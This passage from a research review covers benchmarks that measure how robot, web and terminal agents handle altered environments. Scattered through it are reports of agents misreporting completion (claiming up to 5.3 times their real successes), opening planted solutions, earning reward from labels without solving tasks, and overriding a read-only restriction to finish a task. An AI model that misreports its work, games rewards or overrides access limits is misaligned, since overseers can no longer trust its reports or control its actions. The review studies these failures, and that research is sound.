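Such a recovery could mean that the policy now perceives where objects are, or only that it has memorised more arrangements. Singh and Kanjilal tested this by giving each object in RageVLA's list the position of another, while leaving the camera images correct. In LIBERO's original layouts, where a stored movement would work best, the success rate fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the policy was evidently acting on the positions in the list. RageVLA also succeeded much more often than π0.5 when the target was moved a long way. At 28 cm along one axis of the table, the success rates were 86.5%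 for RageVLA and 10.5% for π0.5. Along the other axis, they were 49.5% and 7%.

These results rule out a fixed set of stored movements, but they don't show that RageVLA's ability extends beyond what its training varied. Random placement can produce the exchanged layouts, so they are no longer unfamiliar to RageVLA. Many changed tasks may also be familiar, since the training moved tasks into any suitable LIBERO scene that contained the objects they name. Success on changed tasks was 0.96 in Object, where such moves are easy, but 0.20 in Goal, which is no better than π0.5. The training did not vary colours or textures, and with altered objects RageVLA scored only 0.45 on Long, where π0.5 scored 0.92. RageVLA probably perceives positions well within a small, closed set of objects and tasks.

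Its comparison with π0.5 also can't separate the effect of the data from that of the design, because RageVLA differed in both. Chen and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by training π0.5 for the same number of steps with and without mirrored or shifted scenes, in which the same instruction requires a different movement. They also trained the model on each original scene together with its altered counterpart. Average success with exchanged positions rose from 36% to 59%.

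In an early version of that experiment, the altered scenes required a different movement but looked much like the originals to the camera. Success on ordinary Object tasks dropped from 94% to 24%, because the policy could no longer rely on the instruction and had no clear visual cue to replace it. In the final version, every Spatial instruction still concerned a bowl, and when the researchers named a different object, the policy picked up the bowl anyway. The training had varied positions but not objects, so the policy had learned to tell only positions apart.

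### Tests on real robots

The same failure occurs outside simulation. Chen and colleagues trained policies for a real UR5e arm on 400 demonstrations, either all in one layout or spread over four. With objects in positions that appeared in none of these layouts, the single-layout policy succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts and the four-layout policy in 30. A third policy, trained on matched pairs of scenes, succeeded in 35. All three succeeded in at least 37 of 40 attempts in familiar layouts, so a conventional test would have scored them about equally.

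Fang and colleagues placed three identical cups in front of a Franka arm. They trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations with the middle cup and one with each of the others. The gripper touched the correct cup in only 20% of attempts when π0.5 was asked for the left cup, and in 30% when it was asked for the right one. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained policies on a small real arm to rotate a carrot and to push back a banana. π0.5 and another policy, OTTER, did both almost perfectly but could not reliably rotate the banana. A policy with separate inputs for the object and the skill rotated it reliably.

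These experiments show that the shortcut also occurs in physical robots, but they don't measure how common it is in robots in everyday use, because the researchers chose narrow training data to bring it out. A robot trained on the same objects in hundreds of kitchens might not learn to reach for one fixed location.

The scores carry over to real robots less well than the kind of failure does. SimplerEnv reproduces real robot set-ups in simulation, and X-VLA scored 95.8% there after broad training. Jiang and colleagues nearly matched this with tiny separate policies, which reached 94.8% after training on 120 simulated demonstrations per task, recorded under nearly the same conditions as the test. A high simulated score can therefore come from broad ability or from very similar training data. No one has established that rankings on these benchmarks match rankings on real tasks, because researchers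 have not agreed on a set of real tasks to use. RageVLA has run only in simulation, and its vision module learned from exact object positions, which are not available in a real kitchen.

### When the scene no longer shows the answer

LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus rearrange a scene before the robot starts, so a policy can pass using only the current image, without remembering earlier events. Memory tests prevent this by hiding something the robot needs later.

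In *MIKASA-Robo-MMM*, Volovikov, Nurtayev and colleagues (2026) designed six such tasks in a simulated kitchen. In one, a picture of a vegetable hangs on the fridge for a few seconds, and the robot must later put that vegetable in a pot. In another, the robot closes one of four drawers, puts an apple on a plate at the far end of the counter, and must then reopen the same drawer. The robot has no map and must work out from its cameras where it is. The researchers define a memory task as one in which the best policy using the history succeeds more often than the best policy using only the current observation.

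They trained five policies with different kinds of memory, and a version of π0.5 without memory, on 1,000 demonstrations per task. The best, HAMLET, succeeded in 10.7% of attempts on average, compared with 1.8% for π0.5. On three of the tasks, including the drawer task, every policy failed all 100 attempts.

Those zeros are weak evidence about memory. A robot that moved perfectly but forgot which drawer to open would still open the right one about one time in four. The policies must also have failed at something else, such as driving back to the drawers, even though the simulator helps the gripper hold objects. The gap between HAMLET and π0.5 is better evidence that memory helps, but at such low success rates it doesn't show how much the robots remember.

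Simpler tasks separate memory from movement more clearly. *Remember what you did?* (2026) compares a policy that keeps a compressed record of its actions with one that has no memory. On a task where the current image contains everything the robot needs, the policy with memory succeeded in 98% of attempts and the one without it in 94%. The gap grew as the researchers hid more of the relevant information.

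Remembering is only part of state tracking. In the kitchen tasks that Volovikov and colleagues describe, the cue disappears but the fact it conveyed stays true, so the robot never has to update its memory of that fact.

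## TimeWarp and related web tests: the same task on changed websites

The LIBERO policies failed when two objects on a table changed places. Web agents face a similar problem whenever a company redesigns its website. A shop's orders may be the same as the day before, but the page that lists them has moved and its filters work differently. Several benchmarks now test agents on the same task across different versions of a site to measure how much such changes affect their performance.

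### Copied websites and live ones

WebArena made tests of web agents repeatable in 2023 by running its 812 tasks on copies of typical websites, including a shop, a forum and an encyclopedia, that researchers host themselves. Online-Mind2Web, from 2025, has 300 tasks on live websites. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (Gaur and Lane, 2026) reports that Online-Mind2Web showed leading agents to be up to 59% less competent on live sites than older benchmarks suggested. Much of that gap came from changing content, but some came from faults in the evaluations, so the gap does not measure the effect of change alone.

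Live sites are realistic, but it is hard to run controlled tests on them. Garg, Caples and colleagues point out in *REAL* that the sites' data and layout change between runs, that testers cannot make a product go out of stock on demand, and that an agent might really buy something. Their benchmark uses copies of 11 well-known sites with fixed prices, dates and messages. Every agent gets the same test, but nothing changes unless the agent changes it, and an agent can succeed just by fitting one layout. On a live site, content, layout and loading times may all change at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused a failure. Testers can avoid both problems by using copies and changing one aspect at a time.

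### TimeWarp: six versions of three websites

*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) has an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions. The designs, recreated from archived pages, imitate different eras of the web. The two oldest have features such as a search box at the bottom of the page and long articles without a table of contents. Version 5 is a present-day design with icons and pop-up advertisements, and version 6 is mostly plain and minimal. Every version has the same articles, products and 231 goals, which makes 1,386 tasks in total. Of these, 768 are for training, which leaves 618 for testing, or 103 per version. People succeeded at 97.1% of the tasks on every version.

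The table shows success rates in per cent. "Text" means the accessibility tree, a structured list of a page's contents like those screen readers use. In the numbered screenshots, each element the agent can use has a label.

| Agent | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, text | 20.7 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 23.9 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, numbered screenshots | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 |
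| Qwen-3 4B, text, untrained | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on v1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on v5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on v1 to v5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Qwen-3 VL 8B's score varied by 8 points between its best and worst website versions when given text, and by 19 points when given numbered screenshots. The model and tasks were the same, so the extra variation must come from the type of input. Ishmam and Marino explain that a redesign changes a page's look much more than its text. Old pages can be easier to read as text because their code is simpler.

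The effect was much weaker in Gemma-3 12B, whose scores varied by 7.4 points with numbered screenshots and 6.5 with text. Qwen-3 VL 8B varied by only one point with plain screenshots, because it failed nearly every task on every version. Five points on one version correspond to about five goals, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

The last three rows concern agents trained to imitate recorded solutions. Training Qwen-3 4B on version 1 raised its success on that version by one point but halved its success on version 5. Training on version 5 produced the opposite pattern, so each agent had learned something specific to the layout in its recordings. The agent trained on five versions scored 29.7% on version 6, which it had never seen, compared with 23.0% before training. But it also had about five times as many recordings as the agents trained on one version. Ishmam and Marino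 found that success rises steadily with the number of recordings in this kind of training, so the variety of layouts may explain only part of the gain.

Recording people's solutions on every version would be expensive, so Ishmam and Marino had people refine one plan per goal, worded to fit any version, and had a teacher agent carry it out on all six. The teacher succeeded at 757 of the 768 training tasks. Training on its actions together with its written reasoning, plans and notes raised Qwen-3 4B's average from 20.4% to 37.7%. Training on the actions alone lowered it to 18.5%, even though the recordings covered all six versions. Training on varied versions is evidently not enough if the agent learns only which actions to copy. All the agents used open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, so the figures are a poor guide to how the largest commercial systems would perform.

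### SkillShift-Bench: procedures that outlive their website

Some agents store procedures that worked, called skills, and reuse them later. In *SkillShift-Bench*, Chen, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether skills learned on one version of a site still work on the next. They used two versions each of GitLab, which hosts software projects, and Magento, which runs online shops, and two visual themes for the publishing system WordPress. For each of 355 tasks, they kept the goal, relevant data, necessary functions and success criteria the same, and checked by hand that a solution existed in every condition.

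A skill can break in three ways, and Chen and colleagues tested each one. The agent may call the skill in the wrong situation, which they tested with the new version of the site. The skill may not find its target on the page, which they tested by altering the styling and underlying code of pages. Or its actions may have no effect, which they tested with a pop-up window that blocks the page until the agent closes it.

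One Magento task asks for the identifier of the newest pending order. On the unaltered old version, the agent calls one skill to open the list of orders and another to filter it by status. The filter is a selection list, so the second skill runs a command to select an option. On the altered page, the filter appears as a table header, so the command causes a type error, and the agent repeats it until it runs out of steps. The agent could still find the order, but the skill works only if the filter is a selection list in its original place.

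In a different kind of failure, the agent was asked for the total of the last five completed orders. On the old version of the site, it found the order list and answered correctly in five steps. On the new version, where the list had moved, it answered in one step with an out-of-date figure. It had a stored way to report a total but never looked at the orders.

These are the average success rates of four skill-learning methods, in per cent, calculated from the paper's results:

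| Condition | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 46 | 36 |
| Altered styling and page code | 41 | 29 |
| Blocking pop-up | 22 | 15 |

Broken skills probably did not cause most of the 10-point fall between versions. One of the methods, ASI, fell by 12 points, from 53.7% to 41.8%. On the new versions it called a skill only about once in ten tasks, and about 14% of those calls failed, which is far too few to explain the fall. Most of the fall probably came from actions that the agent chose step by step, or from useful skills that it did not call. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how well whole agents handle a new version than of how long stored skills keep working.

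Chen and colleagues' fix, MPCR, leaves the skills unchanged but checks candidate actions against the current page before choosing one. It raised average success from 37.9% to 41.3%. The largest gain, from 26.7% to 33.2%, came when a pop-up blocked the old version. On the unaltered new version, the gain was only half a percentage point.

They also proved a bound for an idealised agent that plans from recent tasks only and pays a penalty for departing from its learned habits. Over K tasks, its total shortfall against the best policy for each moment, under the same penalty, grows no faster than

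K^(2/3) · (V + 1)^(1/3)

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. V is the sum of the changes in rewards and transition probabilities from one task to the next, with changes in transitions weighted by the length of a task. Dividing by K gives an average shortfall per task of order ((V + 1)/K)^(1/3). If a site changes eight times as fast, the bound on the average shortfall roughly doubles. The agent must know V in advance to choose how many recent tasks to use, and it needs a finite list of situations in which to count what happened. Neither is realistic on the web, but the result does show that old experience becomes a liability in proportion to how much the site has changed since.

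### WEBSTEP: recording the true state at every step

A final score doesn't show whether an agent never found the order list or found it and misread it. Chung, Byun and colleagues, in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, built the benchmark WEBSTEP to make this distinction automatically. It has 1,800 tasks on ten websites, each with an explicit model of its states and transitions. When the agent clicks, the model updates the state and redraws the page. The log therefore records exactly where the agent was, which facts the site had shown it and what each action changed.

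Each task has exactly one correct item. The other items look the same as it in the search results and differ only on their own pages. Chung and colleagues count exploration as successful if the last item the agent opens before its first final action, such as a purchase, is the correct one. They measure execution as the success rate among runs where exploration succeeded.

Three small agents had nearly equal success rates. Fara-7B passed 31.4% of tasks, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B 31.9% and UI-TARS-1.5-7B 32.6%. UI-TARS scored higher than the other two on exploration (46.3% compared with 43.6%) but lower on execution (50.6% compared with about 56%). In one task, the agent had to find a message from Finley Clark and react to it with a flame. Fara reacted to somebody else's message, while GUI-Owl found the right one but reacted with a tick. Both failed, but a developer would have to fix a different problem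 in each agent.

The averages differ modestly, and the two measures do not account for every success. Multiplying them gives 24% for Fara (43.6% × 55.7%), well below its success rate of 31.4%. Unless the averages weight tasks differently, some runs passed even though the last item the agent opened was not the target.

Chung and colleagues also compared the types of action each agent used with those in a reference solution. On a housing site, OpenAI's agent used the required final action 23.7 percentage points more often than Qwen3.5 but the required filters 15.6 points less often. They recommend training OpenAI's agent to use filters, but this may be unnecessary because an agent can find the right flat without them. OpenAI's agent also had the higher overall success rate, 82.2% compared with 57.9% for Qwen3.5.

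For questions about state tracking, the most useful part of the log is the record of what the site has shown the agent. If an agent chooses a flat that doesn't allow pets, we can use this record to check whether it opened the page with the pet policy but didn't use the information, or failed in its search because it never opened that page.

### Perception or state tracking?

A redesign does not change the facts in the database. In a partially observable Markov decision process, this means the state s stays the same, but the observation function O and parts of the transition function T change. An agent could know exactly which orders exist and what it has done so far, and still fail because it cannot find a button. One can therefore object that these benchmarks test perception rather than state tracking.

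This is largely right for TimeWarp. Giving Qwen-3 VL 8B the page as text removed more than half of the variation between versions. Much of the model's difficulty was therefore visual. The remaining variation could come from changes in how search and navigation work, or from chance.

The objection is even stronger for GauntletBench, which Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues published in June 2026 in *Running the Gauntlet*. Its 100 tasks take place in five less familiar applications: a video editor, a workflow builder, a 3D modeller, a flight analyser and a circuit designer. The best agent completed 19.1% of the tasks, while people without special expertise completed more than 80%. But the tasks also require close attention to images, events over time and three-dimensional shapes. Without the same tasks in a familiar application, nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to unfamiliarity.

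*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by changing how pages respond while keeping their appearance the same. It tested eight models on 149 tasks across ten websites, once in the original form and once with each of six changes. The score is the share of intermediate and final checks passed, averaged over the models.

| Change | Checks passed, in per cent |
|---|---|
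| None | 54 |
| Redundant or misleading page code | 50 |
| Moved, rotated or resized elements | 46 |
| Actions fail at random, with probability 0.35 | 46 |
| Pop-up windows | 43 |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31 |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page does not say so | 26 |

Changes of appearance lowered agents' scores by 4 to 8 points, and the new click rule lowered them by 23 to 28. Trouble seeing the buttons is not a good explanation for the larger drop, since they look the same as before. People passed every check in all seven settings and needed less than one extra step on average to handle the double clicks. The two drops are not strictly comparable, because a click rule can interfere with many steps of a task, and Bai and colleagues could have moved the buttons further.

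The last two rows also show the difference between inferring a rule and applying it. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.0% of checks when the page stated the rule and 28.9% when it did not, so part of its difficulty was inferring the rule. GLM-4.6V passed about 20% either way, which suggests it hardly used the rule even when the page stated it.

This is a rule change, so it still does not isolate an agent's knowledge of current facts. The agents' own reports come closer. Bai and colleagues found that when the click rule changed, agents claimed to have completed up to 5.3 times as many tasks as they really had. Those agents were wrong about the state of the website when they stopped, whatever caused their first mistake.

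*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) tested temporary faults by placing a program between agent and website that could replace a page with an error message. Simulated network errors cut GPT-4o's success on WebVoyager, a benchmark of live sites, from 42% to 2%. Adding an instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error raised it to 41%. The agent could evidently read the error and refresh the page, but by default it treated a temporary fault as permanent. On WebArena, the errors cut success from 12.4% to 3.7% and the same instruction raised it only to 7.1%, while on REAL the instruction did not help at all.

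To test state tracking more directly, a benchmark needs pairs of runs in which the page looks equally clear but the facts differ. *PrimBench* includes such cases on copies of seven websites. In one, the site discards a change but displays "Saved", and the agent can discover this only by going back to check. In another, a newer message contradicts an older one, and the agent must act on the newer. The grader checks the server's data, and each model attempts the same cases both with screenshots and with text alone. If a model trusts the false message in both formats, misreading the screenshot does not explain the failure.

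## Terminal tasks with one assumption broken

An agent may fail on a redesigned website because it misreads a screenshot, but in a terminal it sees only text. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took terminal tasks that an agent had already solved, identified a condition that each solution depended on, and changed it. On one set of tasks, the success rates of seven models fell by 15 to 49 percentage points. Telling the models what had changed recovered most of the loss.

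### Terminal tasks

In a terminal task, an agent operates a computer by typing commands, for example to list files or start a program. The best-known collection is Terminal-Bench. Each of its tasks consists of an instruction, a container (an isolated computer system with the necessary files and programs), a set of tests and a reference solution (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the tests check only the final state of the container, much as SWE-bench checks only the finished code.

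Singh and colleagues used three sources of tasks. Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 tasks made by people, ranging from training a model to recovering lost edits in a code repository. TB-Lite has 100 tasks of graded difficulty, according to Harbor's *openthoughts-tblite*. The third source comes from *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026), for which a language model wrote each task, its container and its tests. Gandhi and colleagues kept a task only if OpenAI's o3 solved it at least once in 16 attempts and its tests failed at the start, so an agent that does nothing can't pass. o3 succeeded every time on about half of the tasks they kept.

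### What a successful run takes for granted

In an example from Singh and colleagues, an agent completes a task by writing its result to a folder called `/workspace`. The instruction doesn't say that the agent can write to this folder, but the run depends on it. The folder then becomes read-only, while the instruction and the tests stay the same. The old series of commands no longer works, but the agent can still finish the task by first restoring write access.

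A task consists of an instruction, an environment and a grader. An "environmental novelty" changes the environment so that one assumption behind a successful run is false. The instruction and grader stay the same, and the task remains solvable.

Whether a change matters depends on the agent's strategy, since a read-only folder is no obstacle to an agent that never writes there. A fixed list of changes, like the six in StressWeb, is therefore hard to apply to terminal tasks, which agents can often solve with quite different commands. Singh and colleagues built a program called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection) that derives the changes from successful runs. It uses four kinds:

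- Perception: what information the agent finds and where, such as a decoy file that resembles the right one.
- Control: which tools and commands the agent can use, such as a missing utility.
- Constraints: what the agent may or can do, as with the read-only folder.
- Dynamics: how commands and programs behave, such as a different time zone or default setting.

The list includes both state changes and rule changes. But every change is made before the agent starts, so nothing the agent observes becomes outdated. AGNI tests whether an agent revises expectations from its training.

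### How AGNI builds a pair of tasks

GPT-5.5 does all the work that needs a language model. It first attempts the original task eight times, and AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails. GPT-5.5 then compares its runs with the reference solution, lists the assumptions they rely on and proposes five changes for each kind that applies. After removing near-duplicates and impractical ideas, it builds the altered container and writes an adapted reference solution. AGNI keeps the pair only if it passes these checks:

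- The adapted reference solution passes the tests.
- The original reference solution fails them.
- GPT-5.5, which gets no hint of the change, passes at least once in eight new attempts.
- Every passing attempt shows that the agent adapted, and no attempt shows an effort to cheat the tests.

In the folder example, the first check would reject a version in which nothing could restore access. The second would reject the change if the reference solution wrote its files somewhere else. The third shows that an agent can work out what to do from inside the container.

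These checks make a pass much more informative than in ALFWorld, where a fixed routine solved every unseen game. The altered tasks are designed so that the known routine fails. Other routines might still have avoided the change, so Singh and colleagues checked the commands that each model ran. The model used the changed component in 91% to 99% of runs on altered tasks, and at most 2.7% of successful runs avoided it. But a pass doesn't prove that the agent noticed the change, because an agent with careful habits may happen to use a method that still works.

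### The adaptation gap and the effect of telling the agent

Each model attempts a task in three forms: the original, the altered version, and the altered version with a short note. The note describes what is unusual about the environment but not how to deal with it. It would say that `/workspace` is read-only, for example, but not how to make it writable. If P is the success rate on each form, then

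- adaptation gap = P(original) − P(altered)
- disclosure gain = P(altered, with note) − P(altered)
- recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap

GPT-5.5 succeeded on 97.0% of the original Endless Terminals tasks and 74.5% of the altered versions, an adaptation gap of 22.5 points. With the note, the seven models regained between 59.2% and 82.1% of their gaps (the recovery fraction), with an average of 71.7%. GPT-5.5 must therefore have regained between 13.3 and 18.5 points. Its success rate with the note was then between 87.8% and 93.0%, still 4 to 9 points below its rate on the originals.

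The note controls for difficulty. An altered task may be harder even for an agent that knows about the change, and the part of the gap that remains with the note roughly measures this added difficulty. On average, 28% of the gap remained. The other 72% came from models having to discover the change themselves. This probably overstates the effect of discovery slightly, because the note also keeps the agent from using up some of its turns, which were limited to 32 per run, on a false start.

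Telling the agent about a change helped less in StressWeb, where stating the double-click rule recovered 18% of the average loss by the same formula. However, that experiment used different models and a different kind of score.

### Seven models on three task sets

Each model attempted every task five times with the same harness, Terminus-2, which lets the model control a terminal through keystrokes. The table shows success rates in per cent.

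| Model | Endless Terminals, original | Altered | TB-Lite, original | Altered | Terminal-Bench 2, original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 93.2 | 71.7 | 88.8 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 75.9 | 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 83.6 | 58.3 | 73.8 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 70.2 | 49.3 | 66.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 52.7 | 17.6 | 28.0 | 13.3 |
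| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 48.3 | 16.6 | 40.0 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 32.4 | 10.3 | 21.1 | 6.9 |

Models that score higher on the originals do not reliably have smaller gaps. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.5, Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were practically tied on the altered tasks, although their scores on the originals ranged from 89.4% to 97.0%. GPT-5.4-mini came second on the originals but fell well behind all three on the altered tasks. GPT-OSS-120B scored 6.7 points higher than Grok-4.20 on the originals but 6.1 points lower on the altered tasks. The original score is still some guide, since the three weakest models on these originals also had the three largest gaps.

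The gap in points can make weak models look more adaptable than they are. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 lost 14.3 points and Kimi-2.6 lost 12.4. But Mistral-Large-3 started at only 21.1, so it lost about two thirds of its successes, while Kimi-2.6 lost about a sixth and GPT-5.5 lost a tenth.

More reasoning before each action often helped. Moving GPT-5.4-mini from low to high reasoning effort raised its success on altered Endless Terminals tasks from 41.5% to 61.9% and cut its gap from 44.0 to 32.6 points. Kimi-2.6, however, did best at medium effort. Reasoning also can't explain all the differences between models, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the smallest gap on these tasks even though its reasoning was switched off.

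### Seeing the evidence without finding the cause

Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label how far each run on the altered Endless Terminals tasks got. An agent "recognises" a change when it treats some evidence of it as unexpected. It "diagnoses" the change when it identifies the cause well enough to respond, and "revises" its strategy when it switches to a method that removes or avoids the obstacle.

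GPT-5.5 recognised the change in 80.6% of runs and Grok-4.20 in 80.0%. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed it in 78.5% of runs and revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. So in nearly a third of the runs where Grok-4.20 noticed the change, it never diagnosed it. This also explains why the note, which gives agents the diagnosis, helped so much even though they often saw the evidence themselves.

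In one task, the agent has to count the log-file lines that contain ERROR, WARNING or INFO. The altered version stores the files in a different text encoding, which puts an extra zero byte after each letter, so an ordinary search returns a count of zero with no error message. One run of GPT-5.4-mini and one of GPT-5.5 both flagged the zero counts as suspicious. The GPT-5.4-mini run then inspected the bytes, decoded the files and passed. The GPT-5.5 run repeated similar searches and reported that the words did not occur.

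Another task asks the agent to restore lost edits to a website, including an updated biography. In the altered version, Git, the program that stores the site's history, reuses an earlier decision to keep the old biography and marks the conflict as resolved. In two runs, Kimi-2.6 read the file and recognised that the old text was still there. It restored the new text in one run, but in the other it wrongly accepted Git's "resolved" status despite what it had just read and declared the task complete.

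Weaker models also repeated themselves more. Grok-4.20 retried a failed approach, or a superficial variant of it, in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. Mistral-Large-3 ended 31% of its runs immediately after a step that had failed or only partly worked. Gandhi and colleagues saw similar repetition on unaltered tasks. After the first error, 49% of commands were distinct in successful runs, compared with 18% in failed runs that got stuck in a loop. Repetition is therefore a general weakness, but it does more harm on altered tasks.

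When agents revised their strategy, they succeeded more often if they had diagnosed the problem first. GPT-5.5 succeeded 96% of the time with a diagnosis and 68% without one, while Grok-4.20 succeeded 64% of the time with a diagnosis and 20% without one. The diagnosis may not have caused the success, because some changes are easier both to diagnose and to overcome. The labels also depend partly on what a model writes about its reasoning, so a model that explains itself less may seem to diagnose less.

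Familiar tools may discourage agents from investigating. Engländer and colleagues gave agents a file editor in addition to the command line. The agents solved more coding tasks but were less likely to open a planted solution they had found. The researchers suspect that agents with an editor start using it straight away instead of first examining their environment.

### Training on altered tasks

Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 8,000 Endless Terminals tasks. In some training versions, half the tasks were altered. They then tested the model on pairs from tasks it had not seen. The last column below is calculated from the paper's results.

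| Training | Original, % | Altered, % | Gap, points | Altered as a share of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 7.1 | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks | 56.9 | 11.1 | 45.8 | 20% |
| ECHO, ordinary tasks | 68.7 | 26.3 | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks and altered versions of other tasks | 56.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 49% |
| GRPO, ordinary and altered versions of the same tasks | 59.8 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 49% |
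| The same, with labelled actions | 64.3 | 37.9 | 26.4 | 59% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO improved the model's performance on the original tasks, but the model was no more likely to keep succeeding when an assumption failed. Engländer and colleagues found a related effect of narrow training. A model fine-tuned on AppWorld's own tasks solved more of them than one trained on broader terminal tasks (44.2% vs. 34.5%), but used planted solutions less often (3.7% vs. 6.3%).

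Replacing half of the ordinary training tasks with altered ones more than doubled the success rate on altered test tasks and barely changed it on the originals. *ECHO* (2026) describes a method that achieved nearly as much without any altered training tasks, by adding a second objective to GRPO, predicting the text that the terminal prints. The gap between original and altered tasks is still large in percentage points because the method also raised success on the originals, but the model kept about twice as large a share of its success on altered tasks as it did with GRPO alone. Learning to predict what commands do may therefore help an agent cope when commands behave unexpectedly.

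The last row adds a requirement that the agent label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Rewarding these labels directly was less successful. One reward gave credit when the agent followed a failure with a "diagnose" or "revise" label and then tried new fixes. The share of failures soon followed by such a label rose from 31.5% to 88.2%, but success on altered tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%. The reward depended on labels and command patterns, not on whether a diagnosis was correct, so the model could earn credit without solving more tasks.

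The test tasks were new, but their changes came from the same pipeline as the training changes, so part of the improvement could come from learning the kinds of changes GPT-5.5 tends to make. TB-Lite is a somewhat stronger test because its tasks come from a different source, and success on its altered tasks rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%. The larger Qwen3-14B showed a similar pattern, rising from 24.6% to 35.5% on Endless Terminals and from 2.9% to 5.5% on TB-Lite. *EnvHarness* (2026) describes a more flexible designer agent that can alter an agent's actions, their effects, its observations or the starting state, while the test of success stays fixed. Training with one such system and testing on changes from another would better show whether the ability is general.

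### One model as builder, solver and judge

GPT-5.5 generates the changes, selects which ones to keep and labels the runs, so its score could be biased in either direction. The changes target assumptions from its runs, which should make the altered tasks harder for it. But AGNI discards any altered task that GPT-5.5 never solves. This could favor GPT-5.5, because other models may face tasks they can never solve.

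The same filter makes the original tasks unusually easy. In Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* leaderboard, which uses the same harness, GPT-5.5 scored 73.2% on the full benchmark and GPT-5.4 Mini scored 44.9%. On the originals in AGNI's pairs, they scored 88.8% and 75.9%. Vals AI used a time limit instead of a turn limit, but the filter probably accounts for much of the difference.

The sizes of the gaps also depend on how Singh and colleagues chose the final test pairs. They sampled pairs across levels of difficulty, measured partly by how much each change lowered the success of GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller model. The average gap therefore does not estimate how often ordinary software changes make agents fail. Selecting pairs this way may also have enlarged the gap for GPT-5.4-mini, the clearest example of a high original score and poor adaptation. The reversal between GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20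 does not have this problem, because Singh and colleagues used neither model to select the pairs.

GPT-5.5 also rated how plausible the changes were, and gave 72% of them at least four out of five. There is some independent evidence that such changes occur. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, including nine in which something outside the container had changed since release. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found that the repairs raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed their ranking.

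An agent may be able to overcome an obstacle that it should leave in place. If an administrator made `/workspace` read-only on purpose, an agent that restores write access would override that restriction. AGNI counts this as successful adaptation because the task still requires the file. Singh and colleagues suggest building separate environments to test whether agents respect access limits.

Finally, each altered task contains only one change, which is present from the start, and none of the models is newer than July 2026. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a rule that changes partway through. The agent sees a series of cases, each described by several numbers, and chooses one of four actions for each. A hidden rule determines the best action, and the agent can test invented cases to learn it. Without warning, the benchmark then replaces one factor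 in the rule and reverses the effect of another.

On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100, GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9 and the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 67.3. Removing the rule change raised the average score of the eight models by 6.2 points, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 14.7. GPT-6 Sol hardly gained, so most of its lost points came from failing to fully learn the original rule. Letting the models see their earlier cases and choices raised the average by 9.4 points, even though the rule still changed.

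## Gaia2 and STT-Arena: environments that change on their own

Gaia2 and STT-Arena change the facts during the task, whereas the altered terminal tasks changed them before the agent started. Gaia2 makes its changes on a clock that keeps running while the agent thinks, and STT-Arena makes them when the task reaches a certain state.

### Environments that wait and environments that don't

Most agent benchmarks are synchronous, meaning that the environment pauses while the model works out its next action. Meta's *ARE* (2025) points out that τ-bench and SWE-bench both work this way. In an asynchronous environment, time passes whether or not the agent acts, and events such as an incoming email follow their own schedule.

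Suppose again that a free slot at the dentist has a 2% chance per minute of going to someone else. If an agent reasons for ten minutes, the slot will still be free in a synchronous version of the task, but in an asynchronous version there is about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) that it will be gone. Only the asynchronous version can show that an agent is too slow or relies on a listing it read too long ago. But a low score there is harder to interpret, because a slow model, an inattentive model or a hard task could each produce it.

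### Gaia2's simulated phone

Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, describe a benchmark built on ARE, Meta's platform for asynchronous environments. The agent operates a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, chats, a calendar, shopping and cabs, through 101 tools. There are ten "universes", each containing the complete phone contents of one invented person. People wrote 800 scenarios, 160 in each of five categories:

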